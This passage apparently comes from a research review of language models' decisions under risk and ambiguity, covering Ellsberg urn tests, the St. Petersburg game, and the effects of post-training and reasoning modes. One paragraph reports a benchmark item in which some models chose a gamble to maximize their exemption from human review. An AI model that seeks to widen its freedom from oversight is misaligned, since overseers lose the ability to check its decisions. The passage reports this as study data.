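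Most of the evidence for this decline comes from the highest temperature. The analysis gives a 98 percent probability that α falls as the temperature rises over the full range, but only 77 percent without the trials at 1.5. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* still describes the relationship as strong, and contrasts it with a weaker one in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude's figure on the same gambles, over temperatures from 0 to 1, is also 77 percent, so this experiment gives little reason to think the two models differ over the range they share.

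The high values of α don't show that GPT-4o is neutral to ambiguity, because Helzner's analysis estimates the model's probabilities from its choices. Suppose a model turns down a bet whose chance of winning is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and takes a known chance of 0.45 instead. The analysis can treat this as a rational choice by a model that believes the first bet has only a 0.35 chance of winning. It can fit a separate belief to each of the 30 gambles, so a model that avoided every ambiguous urn could still have a very high α. Any aversion that such beliefs can't reproduce would lower α and look like random error.

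*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* therefore leaves open whether GPT-4o is ambiguity averse. The recorded choices might still help to answer this, because the gambles differ in value. Some menus probably pair a known gamble with an ambiguous one that is slightly better on an even-handed guess about the odds, so that sticking to known odds means passing up the better gamble. Helzner proposes using the data further by estimating α separately for the three groups of gambles, and by fitting a model of choice that represents ambiguity aversion with its own parameter, a weight on the worst case.

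### A matching probability for words

None of these urn experiments measured matching probabilities. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) comes closest, although it uses words in place of urns. The model chooses between a stated chance of winning a prize and a chance of winning the same prize that the prompt describes only with an expression of uncertainty. The researchers vary the stated chance to find the point at which the model picks each option half the time. If a model picks the stated chance in 40 of 100 trials when it is 50 percent, and in 70 of 100 when it is 60 percent, that point is about 53 percent. Each model has 14 such figures, one for each expression.

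The same procedure would work for urns with little adjustment. It assumes that a model finds two options equally good if it picks each half the time. A model that always picks the option in the same position would also split its choices evenly when the order is randomized, but the researchers could detect this because the split would be even at every stated chance.

The figures for words are instead meant to show what probability a model attaches to each expression, and they can't separate how the model understands a word from its caution about vague bets. Suppose a model treats "likely" as equivalent to a 60 percent chance. It may understand the word to mean 60 percent, or it may understand it to mean 70 percent and value the bet less because the word is vague. A second bet, which pays if the likely event does not happen, would distinguish the two, just as a bet on the second color does.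 A neutral model should treat the second bet as equivalent to a 40 percent chance, while a model that reads "likely" as 70 percent and marks down vague bets might treat it as equivalent to only 20 percent.

### What the urn tests establish together

The two equal-prize experiments have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Tak and colleagues randomized the order, so position can't explain the high rates they found. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a low estimate of the number of red balls can't explain the answers, because the models avoided the unknown urn for black as well. No model took part in both experiments, but each included a Llama model. Llama 3 70B chose the known urn for both colors in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, and Llama 3.1 is not among the exceptions that Tak and colleagues name.

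When two bets are equally good on an even-handed guess about the unknown odds, many models appear to reliably choose the one with stated odds. They are more uniform in this than people, of whom a little under 60 percent count as ambiguity averse in the median experiment. Part of this difference comes from the temperature setting, because a low temperature makes a model's answers more uniform and human samples have no equivalent.

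It is still unknown whether the models are strictly ambiguity averse. They might instead be breaking a tie between bets they value equally, or repeating the textbook answer, since both prompts are close to Ellsberg's original. For Qwen3-4B, tie-breaking is the simpler explanation, because it fits the model's behavior under risk without assuming a separate attitude to ambiguity. For GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, the $110 bet is weak evidence of tie-breaking too. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually turned that bet down, so they may well stay cautious even when caution costs them money, although the bet involved risk and a possible loss.

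A small change to the prompt in *Behavioral Economics of AI* would do much to settle this. The researchers could replace some of the balls in Urn C with white ones that never win, keeping equal numbers of red and black. Urn U can hold anything from 0 to 100 red balls, so different attitudes lead to very different choices.

| Contents of Urn C | Neutral chooser takes | Chooser with weight 0.75 on the worst case takes | Worst-case chooser takes |
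| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 red, 49 black, 2 white | Urn U | Urn C | Urn C |
| 40 red, 40 black, 20 white | Urn U | Urn C | Urn C |
| 20 red, 20 black, 60 white | Urn U | Urn U | Urn C |

The predictions are the same whether the bet is on red or on black. A model that chose Urn C only to break a tie would leave it in the first version, where staying lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point. A model that stayed with Urn C in the second version would give up ten percentage points for known odds, which would be strong evidence of ambiguity aversion.

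Even a test with well-chosen prices could not show where these models' behavior comes from, because they had all been post-trained already. The 12 models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and those that Tak and colleagues tested had also been post-trained. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after each stage of training.

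## Comparing models before and after instruction tuning and preference training

Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so others can test the model before and after each stage. But nobody appears to have published an Ellsberg test comparing checkpoints of the same model.

The closest studies are all about risk. In them, models choose between lotteries with stated odds, name a price for a gamble, or divide money between a risky asset and a safe one. The results can show whether post-training makes a model more cautious or more consistent when the odds are given, but not how it changes the model's responses when the odds are unknown.

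### How to question a base model

A base model asked to choose between two bets may add a third bet or a comment instead of answering, so researchers write prompts that an answer would naturally complete. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, ended their base-model prompts with "Your Answer:". Researchers can also show the model sample questions with answers, as Wang, Li and Chen (2025) did with one of their models in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They replaced the amounts with letters so that the samples wouldn't suggest a taste for risk.

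Researchers can also read the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token instead of its written answer. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) end each prompt with an unfinished data record whose next word should be the decision, then compare the probabilities of the possible decisions.

This comparison can mislead if the model gives the valid answers little probability. Suppose a base model gives "known urn" a probability of 6 percent, "unknown urn" 4 percent and everything else 90 percent. Counting only the valid answers produces a known-urn rate of 60 percent, which is weak evidence of a preference because the model mostly wasn't answering the question. Shapira and colleagues therefore drop any pair of models in which either one gives the valid answers less than 80 percent of its probability on average.

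A base model can also give a valid answer that has nothing to do with the bets. Let s be the share of trials in which the model responds to the bets, and k the rate at which it then picks the known urn. In the remaining trials it picks by position, and if the order of the urns is random, it lands on the known urn half the time:

known-urn rate = s × k + (1 − s) × 0.5

A base model with s = 0.2 and k = 1 has a known-urn rate of 60 percent, which looks close to neutral. If instruction tuning raises s to 0.9 and leaves k unchanged, the rate rises to 95 percent. Tuning has only made the model respond to the question, but a researcher who compared just the two rates would conclude that it had created a strong preference for known odds.

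The control question with 60 winning balls in one urn and 50 in the other can expose this problem. A model that chooses the better urn in only 60 percent of trials has an s of about 0.2. Researchers should use the control on tuned models too, since Olmo3-7B Instruct mostly chose according to the order of the options when Tak and colleagues tested it on the urn questions.

### Tuned models make more predictable choices

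Wang and colleagues gave six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters thousands of choices between two lotteries. In one set of questions the lotteries had equal expected values, and in the other they usually did not. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. This is a curve that gives the worth of each payoff, and its shape represents the model's attitude to risk. Like Helzner, they assumed that a model is more likely to pick a lottery the further its expected utility exceeds the other's. They tried many families of curves and checked how well each fitted curve predicted choices that they had held back.

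| Model | Choices predicted, different expected values | Choices predicted, equal expected values | Risk tolerance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 69.6% | 63.9% | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.9% | 83.0% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 74.9% | 68.6% | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.7% | 68.6% | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% | 55.6% | 24.9 |

A better fit means that a model's choices are more orderly, whether or not they are cautious. A model that always took the riskier lottery would be almost perfectly predictable, as would one that always took the safer lottery. If a model chose at random, the best-fitting utility curve would predict about half its choices correctly. The same would be true if it always answered "A" and the riskier lottery was equally likely to be A or B, because a utility function ignores position. The Llama base model may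 therefore have been hard to predict because it often ignored the lotteries, not because it had a complicated attitude to risk.

The last column of the table is better evidence about caution. It gives each model's score on a 13-question survey that financial planners use, in which a higher score means more tolerance of risk. Both Instruct versions scored lower than their base models, by about two points for Llama and four for Qwen, which suggests slightly more caution. But Wang and colleagues class all these scores as average, and a model that picked answers at random would probably also land near the middle of the scale. (The base models weren't answering entirely at random, because cautious and aggressive prompts moved their scores in the expected directions.)

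The Llama pair is better evidence than the Qwen pair that choices become more orderly after tuning. For the lotteries with different expected values, the two Qwen models have identical results, to two decimal places, in six of the seven families of curves that Wang and colleagues report. They don't explain this, and two different models are unlikely to match so exactly. The Llama result is also weak because it depends on one family of curves. Epstein–Zin predicts 93.9 percent of the Instruct model's choices, while the others predict about 56 percent.

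The last model in the table is a Llama that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. Its poor fit of 60.1 percent may reflect the 50-token limit that Wang and colleagues set on every answer more than any effect of reasoning training on how orderly its choices are. The limit is too short for most chains of thought, and they note that reasoning models often got stuck before giving a final answer.

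The study also cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. It describes the Qwen Instruct model as already aligned with human preferences through its training, so the difference from the base model combines the effects of both stages.

Shapira and colleagues provide related evidence from many more models. They tested how well base models and their post-trained versions predict the share of people who choose each of two lotteries, using 1,001 problems with stated odds. Among the 90 pairs that gave usable answers, the post-trained model was the better predictor 2.2 times as often as the base model. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model was the better predictor almost 10 times as often as the post-trained one.

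They suggest that post-training moves models towards the choices that theory prescribes, which helps them predict people's choices when people roughly follow the theory. This fits the hypothesis that post-training moves models towards the expected-value rule. But predicting people's choices is a different task from choosing, and a base model would also predict badly if it took too little account of the lotteries.

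### Bids in the St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game separates caution from calculation more clearly. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads, and it doubles with each additional toss. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup> and pays $2<sup>n</sup>, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. Because there is no limit to the number of tosses, the expected value is infinite. A player who followed the expected-value rule would pay any price to play, yet people usually offer only a small sum.

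Huang and colleagues asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the game. Most named a modest sum, with a median of $20 at a temperature of zero. To test whether these answers resembled human caution or were just plausible numbers, the researchers changed the game in four ways, which they call mechanism probes.

| Change to the game | Human-like response | Response at the mathematical limit |
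| --- | --- | --- |
| The game stops after 20 tosses | Bid less than in the original game | Bid exactly $21 |
| The player has $10,000 and can play 100 times | Bid more than for a single play with $100, but less than $100 | Bid $100 per play |
| The player has $100 or $10,000 | Bid more when richer, but never everything | Bid everything |
| The player sorts farm produce, is a nurse, or manages computer systems | Bid more in better-paid jobs | Bid an infinite or otherwise extreme amount |

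The $21 is the expected value of the shortened game. Each of the 20 tosses adds $1, and the chance of no heads, which pays $2<sup>20</sup>, adds another $1. Huang and colleagues call a set of bids "computationally rational" if it is at the mathematical limit, and "conditionally rational" if it is neither at the limit nor human-like. A model that bids $20 whether it has $100 or $10,000 is conditionally rational.

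The comparison of base and tuned models uses only three pairs, all from the Qwen3 family. The model used as the base in the third pair may not be a true base model, because its name lacks the word "Base" that appears in the names of the other two. The researchers ran each pair with and without the words "Imagine you are a human".

Tuning lowered bids more often than it raised them. At a temperature of zero, the tuned model bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same in 18 and more in 5. At a temperature of 0.7, it bid less in 20 and more in 10. This is modest evidence that tuning made these models more cautious about risk.

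The models' responses to the probes changed less. At a temperature of zero, computationally rational results fell from 17 to 8 out of 42, and human-like results rose from 2 to 5. At 0.7, computationally rational results fell from 15 to 10, and human-like results fell from 3 to 1. The middle category grew at both temperatures. Most results stayed in the same category, although the study gives the number at a temperature of zero as 30 in one place and 28 in another. A version of the prompt that asks for the expected value first also left most results unchanged. The occupation probe strongly influences these totals because it supplies 18 of the 42 comparisons, none of which changed category.

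The fall in computationally rational results may not be evidence against the hypothesis that post-training moves models towards the expected-value rule, because a base model can reach some of these limits without calculating anything. The prompt gives 10, 20 and 100 as example answers, and the wealth probe tells the model that it has $100 or $10,000. A base model that repeated one of these numbers would often count as computationally rational.

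The shortened game is a better test of calculation because the number 21 appears nowhere in its prompt. At a temperature of zero, tuning made two of the six results in this game more human-like and one less human-like. At 0.7, it moved only one result, which became less human-like. So these three pairs give little reason to think that tuning changed how the models use expected value.

They also can't show whether tuning makes a model able to calculate in the first place, because Huang and colleagues excluded the pairs in which weak arithmetic was most likely to matter. These nine pairs, including base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Olmo 2, failed to work out the game's expected value in preliminary trials.

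### Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

The strongest claim that post-training makes models cautious comes from Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025). In *AI as Decision-Maker*, they report that training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest makes it more risk averse. They compared many models and ran an experiment in which they trained some themselves.

Among the 50 models compared, those ranked safer in a public ranking tend to take less risk, but the relationship is weak. In the two tasks that Ouyang and colleagues highlight, safety rank accounts for only about 8 or 9 percent of the variation in risk rank. The models also differ in size, training data and developer, any of which could explain the link.

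The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers trained five models further on 178 examples, about 60 for each of the three traits. Each example pairs a good reply with a bad one, such as a refusal to explain how to make a bomb and instructions for making it. Ouyang and colleagues call the starting models "base models", but all five had already gone through instruction tuning. The experiment therefore shows how further supervised training on good replies, rather than RLHF or DPO, changes an already tuned model.

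Most of the detailed results are for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which had the weakest ethical training of the five. The researchers made one version for each trait and one for all three together.

| Version of Mistral | Stated willingness to take risks (0–10) | Amount of $10 staked on a gamble | Lottery chosen (1 = safest, 6 = riskiest) | Investment in a stock fund (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
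| Original | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The gamble in the third column has a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67 percent chance of losing it. If winners also keep their stake, each dollar gains 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67, or about 15 cents, on average. Staking all $10 would then maximize expected winnings. The version trained on all three traits staked about $1, and it staked nothing when it had $100 or $1,000. This supports the rival hypothesis that post-training strengthens caution.

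The results for the versions trained on a single trait are less consistent. The Helpful and Honest versions put more into the stock fund than the original did, and the Helpful version also rated itself more willing to take risks. Yet when Ouyang and colleagues asked the models whether they were risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving, all four trained versions answered "risk averse" all 100 times, which suggests that a model's description of itself is a poor guide to its choices.

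Ouyang and colleagues also told each version that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent, to test whether instructions could undo the caution. They conclude that instructions can't easily override training, but their results vary by version and task. The Harmless version followed the instructions more closely than the original model, staking $9.00 when told it was risk-loving and $0.10 when told it was risk-averse. The version trained on all three traits staked nothing and chose the second-safest lottery under every instruction. Its investment in the stock fund barely changed, but its stated willingness to take risks rose from 4.08 under the risk-averse instruction to 6.22 under the risk-loving one.

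Some of this resistance may be a loss of responsiveness, not a firm dislike of risk. The second-safest lottery was option B, and a model that answers "B" 100 times out of 100 under every instruction may have stopped comparing the options. The same version also did much worse on some general tests, falling from 70 to 17 percent on questions about sentiment and from 33 to 10 percent on riddles. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the fall in the sentiment score may have made the model more pessimistic. But the score counts correct answers, so a loss of ability is at least as plausible. A control version of Mistral, trained on a similar number of examples unrelated to ethics, would help separate the effect of the three traits from that of any small round of extra training.

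Across all five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score reduces its risk-taking by 2 to 8 percent, depending on the task. The estimate uses more than 2,000 answers per task, but they come from only five models, so it is much less certain than an estimate from that many independent answers would be. Mistral's ethics score rose by far the most. GPT-4o already scored above 90 percent on each trait, and the extra training had little effect on its ethics score or its risk-taking.

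Another test comes closer to everyday uncertainty because it states no odds. The versions of Mistral read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and judged whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending. Scores ran from −1 for a substantial cut to 1 for a substantial increase. The original model averaged 0.124, and the version trained on all three traits averaged 0.001. This result doesn't measure ambiguity aversion, because the models were forecasting rather than choosing between bets. It may not measure caution either, because "no change" and "no information is provided" both scored zero, so a model that usually found no information would get the same average as one that expected spending to stay the same.

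### Successive checkpoints of one model

None of these studies isolates preference training. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) comes closer. It compares how Olmo 3 checkpoints from three training stages choose between gambles: supervised fine-tuning (which includes instruction tuning), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning may cause most of the difference between the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3. They didn't test the base model, so they can't show how supervised fine-tuning changed its choices.

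This is the best evidence here on preference training by itself, and it doesn't support the idea that preference training makes models more cautious. But it comes from one family of models and only three basic pairs of gambles, and it concerns risk rather than ambiguity. Some questions listed past payoffs instead of stating the odds, so the models had to estimate the odds themselves. Even in those questions, both gambles were presented the same way, so no model had to choose between known and unknown odds.

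An Ellsberg version of this experiment is practical. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) already compares the base, supervised and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 on their tendency to agree with the user. Researchers could give the same checkpoints the earlier choice between an urn with an unknown mixture of balls and one with 49 red, 49 black and 2 white balls, along with the control question.

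If preference training strengthens ambiguity aversion, the DPO checkpoint should choose the known urn more often than the supervised checkpoint while doing equally well on the control. If performance on the control also rises, the formula for the known-urn rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the change comes from the model attending more closely to the urns.

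## Turning reasoning on and off

If supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the difference between the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3, reasoning is the obvious thing to examine next, because the two versions differ in their reasoning. But researchers use "reasoning" to mean three different things. A prompt can ask any model to explain its answer. Some models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. Developers can also train a model on mathematical problems to produce a separate model that reasons by default.

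Turning a model's thinking mode on and off gives the cleanest comparison, because the same trained model answers both times. Comparing a math-trained model with an ordinary one mixes the effect of the training with the effect of writing out reasoning. Asking for an explanation may have no effect on the answer if the model answers before it explains.

Almost all the results are about risk. They show that reasoning moves models towards the expected-value rule, so it is odd that Qwen3-4B still prefers the urn with known odds when its thinking mode is on.

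### One model, with thinking on and off

Tak and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning, on choices with stated odds. The model could take a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100, or gamble on a larger prize with a 30 to 70 percent chance of winning. The gamble's expected value was 5 to 15 percent above or below the sure amount. For example, the model might choose between $20 for certain and a 40 percent chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average.

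They summarized each model's choices with a curve:

chance of gambling = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(τΔ + b)</sup>)

Here Δ is the gamble's expected value minus the sure amount, τ measures how strongly the choice responds to that difference, and b is a fixed lean towards or away from gambling. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B's curve was almost a step at Δ = 0, which means a very large τ. Without thinking, models often had nearly flat curves. A flat curve means that the model takes bad gambles about as often as good ones, not that it is cautious.

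The prompts in this test didn't tell the models to maximize their winnings. Qwen3-4B did so by default.

Two further measures are consistent with this result. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated, whereas people tend to distort them, and it valued each extra dollar about equally. These measures don't independently confirm the result, because in a gamble with a single prize, a model that switches at the expected value will look undistorted on both.

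In another test, models could accept or refuse a coin toss in which they might win or lose between $5 and $14. People usually want the possible gain to exceed the possible loss by some margin. Qwen3 with thinking on showed little sign of requiring a margin and accepted roughly whenever the gain was larger. For several models without thinking, the fitted curve implied that a bigger loss made them more likely to accept, which Tak and colleagues treat as a failure to understand the task.

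With thinking on, Qwen3-4B was still irrational in some tasks. For small goods such as mugs and notebooks, it named an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89, so it would lose $2.72 by buying an item and selling it back. It also wanted less compensation for longer delays. The prompts for these tasks leave out something that a calculation needs, such as what a mug is worth to the owner or what interest rate applies, just as the unknown urn leaves out a probability.

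### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with 360 people and with an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. All of them chose within the same three pairs:

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 | A |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A |
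| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B |

Each pair appeared once as possible gains and once as possible losses, and the researchers varied the order and the instructions.

The leading commercial models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-payoff chooser. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers class as conversational, all had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, but Ge and colleagues had picked pairs on which people tend to depart from the expected-payoff rule. The conversational models did not closely resemble people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with people.

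A low correlation could come from caution or from inconsistency. To distinguish them, the researchers fitted a formula to each model's answers, with separate numbers for risk tolerance, the treatment of probabilities, and decisiveness, which plays the same role as τ. When the odds are stated, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Chat have the same risk tolerance (0.86, where 1 is neutral) and treat probabilities almost identically. But R1's decisiveness for gains is 832, compared with 181 for Chat. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the reasoning model has the same attitude to risk as Chat but acts on it more reliably.

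However, three pairs are too few to determine a model's attitude to risk. The fitted risk tolerance is 0.87 for GPT-5.1, which is slightly risk averse, and 1.33 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, which is risk seeking. With either model's fitted values, the formula still selects the option with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs, so a reasoning model with a perfect score here could be mildly risk averse or mildly risk seeking.

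Three sets of open models help identify what separates the groups. The table gives their fitted decisiveness, first when the task states the odds and then when it lists past payoffs instead.

| Model | Stated odds, gains | Stated odds, losses | Past payoffs, gains | Past payoffs, losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 | 7 | 0.82 |
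| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 0.01 | 17 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 1,000 | 668 | 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 121 | 4.80 | 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |

If two options differ by 0.01 in fitted value, a model with a decisiveness of 57 has a 64 percent chance of choosing the better one. At a decisiveness of 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed, the model is almost certain to choose the better option, and at a decisiveness of 0.01 it chooses at random. When the odds are stated, the version trained for mathematical reasoning is much more decisive in every pair of models. Ge and colleagues conclude that this training is a key difference between the two groups.

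The pairs can't show whether reasoning training alone is enough, because the Think and Thinking versions also write a chain of thought before they answer. Tak and colleagues' results suggest it isn't. Qwen3 has had the same reasoning training whether its thinking mode is on or off, but its choices under risk followed expected value much more closely with thinking on.

### Past payoffs in place of stated odds

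In research on reasoning, the past-payoff task comes closest to testing choice under unknown odds. Ge and colleagues replaced each option's probabilities with 20 or 100 payoffs drawn at random using those probabilities. For example, a model might see 15 payoffs of 100 and 5 of zero. The researchers call the resulting change in behavior the description–history gap.

All the commercial models moved away from the expected-payoff chooser when given histories. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and the conversational models a long way. The gap was also large for nearly all the open reasoning models. People instead moved closer to the expected-payoff chooser.

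For the three commercial reasoning models, the fitted values for risk tolerance and the treatment of probabilities are all within 0.02 of neutral. They seem to have treated past frequencies as probabilities and calculated as before, which is roughly what an ambiguity-neutral chooser would do.

Part of the gap may be due to chance in which payoffs were drawn. In a list of 20 payoffs, one extra win of 100 raises the average by 5, while the true difference in the first pair is only 0.36. A model that averages the payoffs correctly can therefore prefer the option with the worse underlying odds.

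The results with histories also qualify the same study's earlier finding that preference training had no systematic effect. When the models see histories, Ge and colleagues' estimate of decisiveness for gains is higher after DPO than before it in all three series of Olmo 3 checkpoints. It rises from 22 to 1,000 in the 7-billion-parameter Think series, from 418 to 1,000 in the 32-billion-parameter Think series, and from 1.4 to 2.9 in the Instruct series. The estimates are rough, and more decisive choices aren't necessarily more cautious. But preference training may matter more when a model has to estimate the odds itself.

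None of this tests ambiguity aversion, because both options were presented as histories of outcomes. A history also gives the chooser evidence about the odds, unlike Ellsberg's unknown urn.

A mixed version of the task would come much closer. Suppose one urn has a stated 55 percent chance of winning, and the other has an unknown mixture but has produced 3 wins in 5 draws. Someone who initially thought every mixture equally likely would now estimate the unknown chance at (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57 percent. After 12 wins in 20 draws, the estimate would be 13/22, or 59 percent. An ambiguity-neutral chooser with the same initial belief would pick the unknown urn both times. An ambiguity-averse chooser might pick the urn with the stated odds after 5 draws and the unknown urn after 20.

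*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw repeatedly from four decks of cards and must learn the unknown odds and payoffs from feedback. Two decks pay more at first but do worse over time. All five models beat the 120 human players. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no thinking mode, had the highest median score, so the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had no clear advantage.

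When the same researchers stated the odds, the reasoning models did stand out. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a player sees ten boxes, for example six red and four blue, and stakes points on which color hides a coin. If a correct guess wins as many points as a wrong guess loses, staking as much as possible maximizes expected points, even at six to four. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90 percent whatever the ratio, while GPT-4o generally staked under 50 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro under 30. People staked little at six to four and more as the odds improved. The models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides reasoning, so this result is only suggestive, but it fits the other evidence that reasoning has its clearest effect when the odds are given.

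### Asking for a calculation or an explanation

Prompting a model to calculate is a weaker intervention than turning on a thinking mode. Huang and colleagues told 28 models to work out the expected value of the St. Petersburg game before naming the most they would pay to play. The expected value is infinite, but 23 models still made finite bids, compared with 25 or 26 without the instruction. The median bid stayed at $10 at one temperature and $20 at the other. Thinking mode was off for most of the models.

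The models could do the mathematics. When the game stopped after 20 tosses, at least 25 of the 28 bid exactly its expected value of $21 without being told to calculate. The original game has an infinite expected value, which nobody can pay, and the prompt asked for a specific number of dollars. When the mathematical limit was finite, calculating first sometimes changed the bids. With $10,000 to spend on 100 plays, it raised the number of models bidding the limit of $100 per play from 15 to 22 at a temperature of zero. The finite bids in the original game may therefore reflect the awkwardness of an infinite answer as much as any resistance to the rule.

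Asking for an explanation has had mixed effects on choices under risk. Ge and colleagues asked models for a letter alone, a letter with a one-sentence explanation, or a letter with a brief mathematical explanation. The one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the expected-payoff chooser, but the mathematical one often took them further away again. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this, because it asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, and a model that follows this literally chooses before it does the math. That can't be the whole reason, since a one-sentence explanation written after the choice shouldn't have helped either.

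Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered OpenAI models a choice between a 50 percent chance of winning 20 game tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The older models were closer to risk neutral when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking before answering. Showing all the sure amounts together, instead of one at a time, had a similar effect. Both changes make it easier to calculate the gamble's expected value and compare it with the sure amount. The models' built-in thinking modes were off, so these effects came from prompting alone.

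### What models write before they choose

Mikaelson and colleagues also examined the reasoning in the models' replies to more realistic problems, again with stated odds. When a model made the risk-neutral choice, its reply either treated expected value as the only relevant factor or gave it more weight than other considerations. When a model made the cautious choice, its reply gave those other considerations more weight.

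In one problem, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a certain return and an even chance of 12 or 2 percent a year. Claude Opus 5 noted that the gamble averaged 7 percent but chose a certain 6 percent, because a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. In another problem, an AI system can have a fixed share of its decisions exempted from human review or gamble on a larger share, which averages 45 decisions in 100. Claude Opus 5 preferred a certain 14, on the grounds that it shouldn't be trying to maximize its own autonomy. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average of 45 and chose the gamble over a certain 34.

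To see how general this was, the researchers collected 13,538 replies in which older and newer models from seven families did not choose the option with the higher expected value. Two AI judges coded the replies and were not told which model wrote them. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93 percent of these replies. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62 percent), GPT-4o (52 percent) and Llama 3.3 (31 percent). Miscalculation accounted for at most 5 percent of any model's replies in this set, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11 percent.

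So most of these models could identify the option the rule favored but chose the other one. Details of the story overrode the numbers more often in several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, than in their successors. Newer models were also more likely to ignore the story. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6.

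Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a written explanation may not show what drove a choice. They examined the reasoning that models included in their replies, not the models' hidden chains of thought. Even a hidden chain may not match the answer, as in the earlier case of a model that argued for "Indifferent" and then chose $30. A model that mentions expected value in its reply could be justifying a choice it would have made anyway.

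Editing the reasoning would be a stronger test. In the autonomy problem, a researcher could change the calculated 45 to 25, which is below the certain option's 34, and let the model continue from there. If the model then takes the certain option, its choice probably depends on the calculation.

### Why the known urn stays in favor

With thinking on, Qwen3-4B prefers the known urn, which may be a way of breaking a tie or a real aversion to ambiguity.

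The curve that Tak and colleagues fitted to risky choices shows how a tie-break could produce both results. Let Δ now be the expected value of the known bet minus that of the unknown bet, and let b be a lean towards the known urn. The prizes in the urn test were equal, so Δ is zero for a model that puts the unknown chance at one half. The model then chooses the known urn at a rate of 1/(1 + e<sup>−b</sup>), which does not depend on τ. Thinking can therefore change this rate only by changing b, however sensitive it makes the model to expected value.

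A lean like this would barely show in the risk experiment, where no choice was an exact tie. With b = 3 and τ = 20, it would move the switching point by only 15 cents.

Suppose instead that the model has no such lean but is ambiguity-averse and treats the unknown urn's chance of winning as 40 percent. With both prizes at $30, the known bet is worth $15 to it and the unknown bet $12, so a larger τ strengthens its preference for the known urn. The table shows how often the model picks the known urn under each explanation as the unknown urn's prize rises, with τ set to 1 without thinking and 20 with thinking. The numbers are illustrative.

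| Unknown urn pays | Tie-break, no thinking | Aversion, no thinking | Tie-break, thinking | Aversion, thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 | 95% | 95% | 95% | over 99% |
| $31 | 92% | 93% | under 1% | over 99% |
| $35 | 62% | 73% | under 1% | over 99% |
| $40 | 12% | 27% | under 1% | under 1% |

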